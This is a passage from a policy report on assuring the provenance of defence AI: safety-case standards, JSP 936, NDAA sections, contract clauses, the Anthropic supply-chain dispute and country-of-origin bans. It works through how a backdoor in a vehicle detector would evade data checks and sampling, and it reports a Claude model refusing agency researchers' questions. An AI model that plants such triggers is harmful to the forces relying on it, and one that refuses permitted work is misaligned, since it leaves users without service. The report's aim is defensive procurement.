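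Manufacturers will also need an agreed way to produce this evidence. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, described in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Anyone who wants to cite the standard in a contract should first confirm that the final version is out.

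Medical regulation offers the most useful idea for updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a set of future changes when it approves the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the force could adapt for the detector:

- **Description of modifications:** retraining on more images of the same six vehicle types, from the force's own drones and with the same base model.
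- **Modification protocol:** how the contractor will collect, label and test, with pass marks set in advance, including at least 90% for every vehicle type.
- **Impact assessment:** the risks, such as getting worse at one type while improving at another, and how the tests would reveal them.

Version 1.1 would have failed under this plan because it recognised only 80% of buses. The FDA counts a medical device's failure to meet a pre-set mark as a deviation from the plan. A company that sells the changed device anyway may face seizure of its products or a court order. An armed force would have to write its own penalties into the contract.

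FDA recommends limiting the approved changes to a small number of specific modifications that the company can test, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. Switching to another supplier's model would probably not qualify. Such plans could therefore speed up retraining of the detector but would do little for DoD's aim of using the latest commercial models within 30 days of release. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the newer edition includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a change.

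ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in safety-related systems in road vehicles and includes guidance on datasets and the safety argument. It mainly addresses faults and poor performance, while carmakers handle attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality in any field and provides ways to measure properties such as completeness, balance and traceability, but each organisation has to choose its own pass marks. The force could use the series to define "complete" the same way for every supplier.

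| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published in March 2024; EASA released a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 for ten weeks of comments |
| EASA detailed specifications for AI | Proposed in November 2025; a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish in June 2026 |
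| FDA guidance on change control plans | FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final edition of August 2025; non-binding |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a less settled form than a full standard |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Main parts published in 2024 and 2025 |

### What JSP 936 requires

MOD's own rules deal with provenance directly. MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. The compulsory items include the following:

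- **Data:** Teams must assure and record provenance from collection until the AI takes the data in. They must keep training, test and verification data separate, and control versions of the data as strictly as versions of the AI.
- **Models:** Every model for real-world use must come with enough relevant information for people to judge the risk of using it, reusing it or developing it further. JSP 936 recommends, but doesn't require, that this include assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied that they have appropriate access to the relevant information.
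- **Updates:** Teams must test both old and new behaviour.
- **Suppliers:** AI from outside must meet the same level of confidence as AI that MOD develops itself. Suppliers must show that they are competent to deliver it, and explain why any third-party software in the product doesn't undermine confidence.

The provenance rule also covers third-party data. One of its aims is to ensure that the data contain no vulnerabilities planted by an adversary. Provenance records alone cannot show this, but JSP 936 also requires teams to analyse the risk of data poisoning early and include it in the wider safety case. On this point, JSP 936 suits a defence buyer better than AMLAS, which includes security requirements only if they affect the safety of the model's output.

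MOD doesn't expect full compliance yet. The cover note describes many of the requirements as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't meet a requirement may adapt it, but must assess and manage the extra risk.

JSP 936 remains in force, and MOD calls it the principal policy framework for adopting AI. UK Defence Journal reports that each major MOD organisation has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ethical principles behind it. MOD promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review is due around November 2026.

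Suppliers may struggle to find out what counts as enough evidence. MOD planned a second part with detailed guidance, but it was not available to the public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a tool for discussing MOD's AI ethics. The law firm Burges Salmon says the Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook that indicates how MOD expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

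### Models without a fixed task

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn a fixed task from labelled examples before delivery. The vehicle detector fits that description well, but an office chatbot doesn't. A staff officer may ask the chatbot to summarise a repair log and then to compare responses to a border crisis, and nobody can list the hazards of every possible answer. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's proposed specifications also leave generative AI for later.

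A force can still write a safety case for one use of the chatbot. It might claim that the chatbot is acceptably safe for summarising repair logs, provided an engineer checks each summary against the original. The force also has to enforce that limit, because if staff can type anything into the same window, the case covers only a fraction of what they do with it. It could give this version only to maintenance staff and check a sample of their questions for other uses.

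JSP 936 excludes common office tools where the material they produce is low-risk. This seems sensible for a leave notice, but staff could use the same tool to draft an intelligence summary, so the force has to classify the task as well as the product.

### Secret training data

The data argument in AMLAS covers all the data used to develop and test the model. With a commercial chatbot, the force may know almost nothing about most of that data. JSP 936 requires documented provenance for all training data and makes no exception for data the supplier keeps secret. If this rule is read strictly, MOD can't meet it with most leading commercial models. MOD would have to adapt the rule and explain how it would manage the extra risk.

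Independent checking can make up for some of the missing evidence. EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output. AMLAS also allows less demanding requirements for the model if another part of the system provides a backup.

Such checks may catch only one kind of mistake. An analyst who examines every vehicle that the detector reports as military will notice a misread bus, but will never see a tank that it labelled as a civilian lorry. To find those, someone also has to examine images in which the detector reported nothing military. If analysts look at a random 1% of them, and 300 show a tank that the detector has missed, the chance of seeing at least one is

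$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

On average, though, about 100 such images would go through before an analyst saw one. This monitoring can shorten a backdoor attack but probably won't prevent it, so it is a weak substitute for provenance if missing a single tank could be disastrous.

### Deliberate attackers

Safety engineers often estimate how frequently a fault will occur by chance, but an enemy can trigger a backdoor on purpose. Suppose the detector recognises 96% of tanks in tests where no tank carries the blue diamond. If the enemy paints the diamond on half its tanks and the backdoor always works, the detector will recognise only 48% of the enemy's tanks overall, even though the test result was correct for tanks without the diamond.

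Civil practice tends to treat this problem separately. EUROCAE planned a report on information security for AI in aviation alongside the main standard, targeted for December 2026. The data checks in AMLAS could also miss the 300 poisoned images, because the images could be relevant and too few to upset the completeness or balance of the set. The accuracy check might catch them, but even if every other label were correct, they would raise the share of disputed labels by only about 0.15 percentage points.

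The force can add a claim that nobody has planted a fault in version 2.0. It would support this with the list of people who could change the data or labels, the second firm's relabelling and the search for backdoors. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't justify a precise probability. In an honest case, the force would acknowledge this and explain what protects the mission if the claim is false. For example, it could compare the detector's reports with radar or with a second model built from a different base model and trained on data labelled by a different firm.

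JSP 936 allows teams to argue that an AI system carries no more risk than the people or equipment it replaces. This argument is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, since tired analysts miss vehicles too, but it works less well for planted faults. Twenty analysts are unlikely to overlook the same tank, whereas twenty ground stations running the same detector could all fail on the day the enemy first uses the trigger. The force therefore has to compare the AI's risk with that of what it replaces on the worst plausible day as well as on an average one. JSP 936 forbids the team to adopt the AI if the remaining uncertainty is too risky for the intended use.

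## Putting provenance duties into law and contracts

The force's safety case depends on records that companies hold and will often hand over only if a law or contract requires it. US law now imposes several relevant duties, but most bind DoD rather than its suppliers, so DoD still has to write them into contracts.

### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026

Congress sets US defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and four of its sections directly concern where AI comes from and who has changed it.

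The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a security policy for all of DoD's AI. The policy must address supply chain attacks, model tampering and "model serialization attacks", which use files that run harmful code when opened. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. DoD must then review its current practice and report to Congress, including on the risks from unauthorised AI software and from models made in foreign countries of concern.

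U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework covering data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft. The framework applies to the finished system, its weights, the training methods and the data used in development. DoD must then amend its purchasing rules, or do something similar, to make companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI follow the framework.

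Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the section closes a dangerous gap and will reward suppliers who build in security from the start. It may, but Congress set no deadline for the framework. The section is also mainly about protecting data and models, and a supplier could fully protect a dataset that was already poisoned. DoD will therefore need to make the supply-chain part of the framework cover where the data came from.

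U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team to write a standard assessment for AI models, including requirements for documenting how developers made them. This is probably DoD's best chance of getting the same provenance record from every supplier. However, assessment is compulsory only for "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. The invented vehicle detector would fall below that threshold if 60 analysts used it, however serious its mistakes, while an office chatbot would easily pass it.

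The fourth section, 1532, bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. The main deadlines are as follows:

| Section | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1532 | Remove DeepSeek and High Flyer AI from DoD systems; contractors stop using it for DoD work | 17 January 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Develop and implement the security policy | 16 June 2026 |
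| 1513 | Develop the security framework | None, but a progress update was due on 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice | 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess every major system | 1 January 2028 |

It is unclear whether DoD met the deadlines that have passed. The reports, updates and briefings go to congressional committees, and none of these sections requires DoD to publish them. Congress itself imposed the ban on contractors' use of DeepSeek, so the ban doesn't depend on any DoD paperwork.

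According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the same law requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. It also requires the Director of National Intelligence to have DeepSeek removed from the intelligence agencies' systems.

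### DoD's "unbiased AI" contract language

Some duties come from the executive branch, such as DoD's September 2026 instruction on recording the AI used in software development. To carry out President Trump's 2025 executive order on "woke AI", the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to put new terms into every future contract for a large language model. Agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts.

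DoD issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance gives buyers three templates: one for choosing what a supplier must disclose, one for the request for bids and one for the contract. The contract language is meant to ensure that models are truthful and ideologically neutral, although people who test models for bias disagree about what "unbiased" means.

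The documents that suppliers must provide are more useful for provenance than the principles. MeriTalk lists usage policies, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report suspect outputs. For riskier uses, DoD officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. The duties extend to subcontractors involved in providing the AI. If DoD sends written notice that an output appears to break the rules, the contractor has 15 business days to respond. DoD treats these terms as material, so it has a contractual basis to act if the contractor doesn't correct the problem.

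The contractor has fifteen business days, or three weeks, to respond, and the response may not include a repair. That may be reasonable for a dispute over a chatbot's account of history. But if the detector examined 10,000 vehicles a day in the force's drone footage, it would examine another 210,000 before its contractor had to reply.

The detector probably falls outside these rules anyway because it isn't a language model, so they would apply only if DoD chose to extend them. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* adds that the White House rule exempts national security systems managed by DoD, as well as language models acquired under free open-source licences. The disclosure duty is therefore weakest for some systems where a planted fault could do the most harm.

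### Bills that would require incident reports

No general law yet requires AI suppliers to tell DoD when somebody steals or tampers with a model. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed one in October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies with DoD AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access the weights and training, any unauthorised access or sabotage, and worrying behaviour by their models. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of determining that they were material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

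Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill, S. 4656, on 2 June. In the text from U.S. Congress, covered contracts include those for training, fine-tuning, evaluating or hosting a model. PolicyRisk's *S4656* describes similar deadlines of 72 hours and seven days, and adds that a report would have to state whether anyone had accessed or altered weights or data, which an investigator would need to know first. The bill had no cosponsors when PolicyRisk summarised it.

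Either idea could also become law through the fiscal 2027 NDAA. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft text lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, alongside a framework for deploying models rapidly. An amendment filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have DoD issue voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI contractors. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's reporting duty as part of the NDAA too.

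Congress hadn't agreed on the final bill by mid-November. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass it before Democrats took control of both. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected it to "get resolved at the same time" as the defence spending bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses. Until one passes, DoD gets these reports only where a contract or another rule requires them.

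### The dispute over Anthropic

In March 2026 DoD used supply-chain law against Anthropic, an American company, after the two failed to agree on a contract term. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the terms for DoD had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 DoD asked the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

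On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without restrictions. The company didn't agree, and on 3 March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

DoD's first main argument, about provenance, was that Anthropic could access its models through a backdoor after DoD had installed them. Such access would let a supplier alter or disable a version that the buyer had already tested. The government later dropped this claim, and the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access.

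The government's other arguments didn't depend on remote access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory deliver an altered update. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential DoD operation would violate its terms. DoD feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also said it could no longer trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

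Anthropic answered that its limits were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing. The refusals came from the commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using instead of the government version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The company considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and thought existing law wasn't written for AI surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had never objected to a particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence Steptoe describes. He also offered to help DoD move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic argued that supply-chain law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors, and that DoD was punishing it for speaking out.

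The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its model. DoD had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that DoD is free to choose its own AI supplier.

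On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the two laws differ. The law at issue before Lin, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. The majority held that the FASCSA standard requires no bad motive, and that DoD acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

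Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the Act as dealing with deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk merely for being willing to enforce limits that DoD considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed in support of Anthropic, makes much the same criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

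A buyer can read and reject an open contract term before signing, whereas sabotage works because the buyer doesn't know about it. Using one label for both makes the label less informative for anyone who wants to know whether a model has been tampered with. There is also a real argument for using one label, because the words "any person" are broad and a commander whose software stops working has the same problem whether the supplier is hostile or principled.

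On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree because it had reversed similar rulings before.

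In the meantime, Lin's injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in effect. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products when a contracting officer directs them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to identify direct and indirect uses and to check what any certificate covers. A contractor without a bill of materials could hardly sign such a certificate with confidence, because an Anthropic model may be inside another company's product.

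Given the dispute, other buyers should settle the terms for remote access and model refusals in the contract. They can also test for refusals by giving the model a few hundred randomly chosen mission tasks.

### Allied rules

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The vehicle detector would therefore be exempt, unless a police force later used it for ordinary law enforcement. The Act does cover the general-purpose models behind commercial chatbots. Companies that sell these models in Europe must publish a summary of the content they trained on, and most must give technical documentation to firms that build on the model. A defence ministry can read the public summary. It is too general to show whether the data included a particular poisoned page, but it would fill part of an otherwise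 empty entry.

In the UK, JSP 936 requires MOD teams to record provenance, but a supplier has to help only if its contract says so. The Procurement Act 2023 lets public buyers exclude a supplier that threatens national security, and ministers can add such a supplier to a debarment list. These powers are aimed at dangerous companies, so they would not help if an honest contractor's labelling firm had employed a saboteur.

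The principles for responsible AI that NATO members adopted in 2021 include traceability, but they don't specify which records a buyer should demand. There appears to be no binding alliance-wide rule on training data, so two allies that want to share the detector will probably have to agree on its records themselves.

### Clauses for the vehicle detector

Because the law places so few duties directly on suppliers, the contract has to set most of their obligations. A first draft for the invented force might contain the terms below. The incident deadlines follow the Banks–Gillibrand bill, and the other periods and percentages are illustrative.

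| Clause | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | With every version, the contractor delivers a bill of materials, the source register and signed records of each step. It writes "unknown" where it doesn't know. |
| Notice of change | The contractor gives 30 days' notice of any change that could alter the detector's output, including changes to labels, code, settings or subcontractors. |
| Version retention | The contractor keeps each version, with its data and training code, until five years after the force withdraws it. The force keeps its own copy and may reinstall it at any time. |
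| Remote access and refusals | The contractor has no way to change or disable an installed version. It lists every use it forbids and every kind of request the system is built to refuse. |
| Audit | The force, or an independent examiner, may inspect the data and logs at five days' notice, choose its own samples and repeat the fine-tuning run. |
| Subcontractors | The contractor names every firm that supplies data, labels or training, and puts the relevant duties into their contracts. |
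| Incidents | The contractor reports suspected tampering or theft within 72 hours of discovery, and other material faults within seven days. |
| Remedies | For false or missing records, the force may withhold the last 20% of the price, require retraining at the contractor's expense or end the contract. |

The contract should protect honest use of "unknown" in the disclosure clause. If the contractor is penalised as heavily for an honest gap as for a false entry, it has a reason to guess. The force should accept "unknown" for the base model's training data, because it knew about that gap when it agreed to the design, but should treat an invented source as a breach.

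The notice clause refers to the detector's output because a clause limited to "new model versions" would not cover changes such as the edit to Grok's system prompt. Urgent security patches need an exception, perhaps with same-day notice.

A supplier can truthfully promise that it followed certain steps, used certain files and told the force about everything it found. It would be a mistake to demand a promise that the model contains no backdoor, because no test can establish this. The demand would favour careless suppliers, who would sign, over careful ones, who would refuse or raise their prices.

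Because a hosted chatbot runs on the supplier's computers, the contract should require notice and approval of changes rather than ban remote changes. The force could also require the supplier to keep each version available for 90 days after announcing its replacement, and to provide the full text of every system prompt and filter that applies to the force's users.

Penalties work only if the supplier expects the force to discover a breach. Suppose the labelling firm could gain $g$ by breaking its contract, an audit would catch it with probability $p$, and the penalty is $F$. If the firm cares only about money, the penalty deters it when

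$$pF > g$$

If the firm could save $50,000 by secretly having an unapproved AI model label half the images, and an audit would catch this one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $250,000 to deter it. A small firm might go bankrupt before paying that. If better audits catch it four times in five, a penalty above $62,500 is enough. The force would therefore do better to spend money on audits than to write a large penalty into the contract. A saboteur working for a foreign state isn't trying to save money, so none of this deters them.

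### Trade secrets, cost, small suppliers and delay

Companies have the strongest case for secrecy over the list of data sources used to train a commercial model. The force can compromise by accepting a sealed deposit, in which the supplier gives the list to an independent third party and gives the force only its hash. If a fault appears later, an examiner opens the list, uses the hash to confirm that it is the original, and tells the force only whether the suspect source is on it. The supplier could have left sources off the list before depositing it, so the force should also be able to have an examiner compare the list with the training logs.

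An attachment to DoD's October guidance accepts that firms closer to a model's original developer can usually provide more information, Harper reports. This is realistic, but it could encourage companies to sell poorly documented models through resellers. A buyer could require the reseller to obtain a signed statement from the developer, or to record that the developer refused.

Some checks are cheap. Relabelling a tenth of the detector's images would cost roughly $4,400 at $40 an hour. Staff to maintain records and answer auditors cost more, and that cost doesn't shrink with the contract. If it is $100,000, that is 0.05% of a $200 million contract but 10% of a $1 million one. Heavy provenance duties could therefore leave DoD with only its largest suppliers.

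Congress anticipated part of this problem in section 1513 by calling for requirements narrowly tailored to what each company does. The labelling firm, for example, needs to keep its instructions and a log of who labelled what, and to sign the finished labels. It doesn't need the security of a laboratory that holds valuable weights. The force could also supply the software and pay for the record-keeping as a separate item, so that bidders can't win by leaving it out.

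Exempting small firms altogether would be risky. The labelling firm handles all 200,000 images, although its contract is a tiny fraction of the $100 million at which the Banks–Gillibrand duties would begin. A price threshold is a poor way to find the people who could poison a dataset, though it makes sense for protecting the most advanced models from theft. The force should base each firm's duties on what that firm can alter.

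Delay is a fair concern too, and Congress told DoD to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development when it writes the section 1513 rules. A 30-day notice period is hard to reconcile with DoD's aim of using new models within 30 days of release. But the notice period can run while the supplier finishes its own work, and the parties can agree some routine changes in advance, as medical regulators do. Keeping records adds little time if staff make them as they go, whereas reconstructing them after a fault can take months and may be impossible if nobody remembers what happened.

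Large AI companies may refuse contract terms that impose provenance duties. DoD has more bargaining power than most buyers, and it has shown in the dispute over lawful use that it will give up a leading supplier over a contract term. Smaller countries may have to buy jointly to get the same disclosures.

### Banning models by country of origin

The U.S. ban on AI from certain companies is narrow, which limits its value as a quick alternative to provenance paperwork. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* automatically bans only AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, or by firms that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20% stake. It required DoD only to consider excluding AI from other companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under the unmitigated control of one of those countries. DoD can also waive the ban case by case, for example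 for research, testing or critical missions.

There are good reasons to treat a model's origin as a risk. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer might be unable to refuse an order to plant a fault. Testers can't reliably find a well-hidden backdoor, and a hosted service could change after testing. A ban takes effect at once, without waiting for a better detector, and excludes models with a higher starting probability of a backdoor in the earlier calculation.

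A buyer has to know a model's lineage before it can enforce the ban in section 1532. Cursor didn't disclose at launch that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. Section 1532 wouldn't automatically cover Composer 2, because its base model came from Moonshot AI, not DeepSeek. Congress didn't mention models that other firms fine-tune or distil from DeepSeek's, so their status is unclear. CrowdStrike found skew in a distilled model, which suggests that a fault could carry over when another developer adapts a model.

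Suppose that DoD bans one base model and considers 100 hosted products, 20 of which descend from it. If only 12 of those 20 suppliers admit this, a ban that relies on declarations misses eight products. Testing the other 88 products at the rates reported for Stemma (about 88% of related pairs found, 1% of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged) would find about seven of the eight and wrongly flag about one of the 80 unrelated products. Testing therefore makes the ban much more effective, but the ban was supposed to replace such tests.

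A ban also gives no assurance about the models it allows. An American developer may train on the same poisoned web pages as a Chinese one, or hire a labelling firm with a dishonest worker. If the labelling firm for the vehicle detector used a DeepSeek model to suggest labels, the detector's weights would not be derived from a Chinese model's weights. The firm might still have breached the rule against using DeepSeek in DoD contract work, but DoD would be unlikely to notice without a record of how the firm made its labels.

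A ban on suppliers that a hostile state can compel seems sensible for hosted services, because the buyer can't freeze the model and test it. The case for a ban is weaker for an open model that engineers can copy, test and run on an isolated network, but even a small chance of a planted fault may be too much in a system that helps choose targets. In either case, the contract should define banned origin by lineage, so that it covers models fine-tuned or distilled from a banned model and models trained on data that a banned model labelled or generated.
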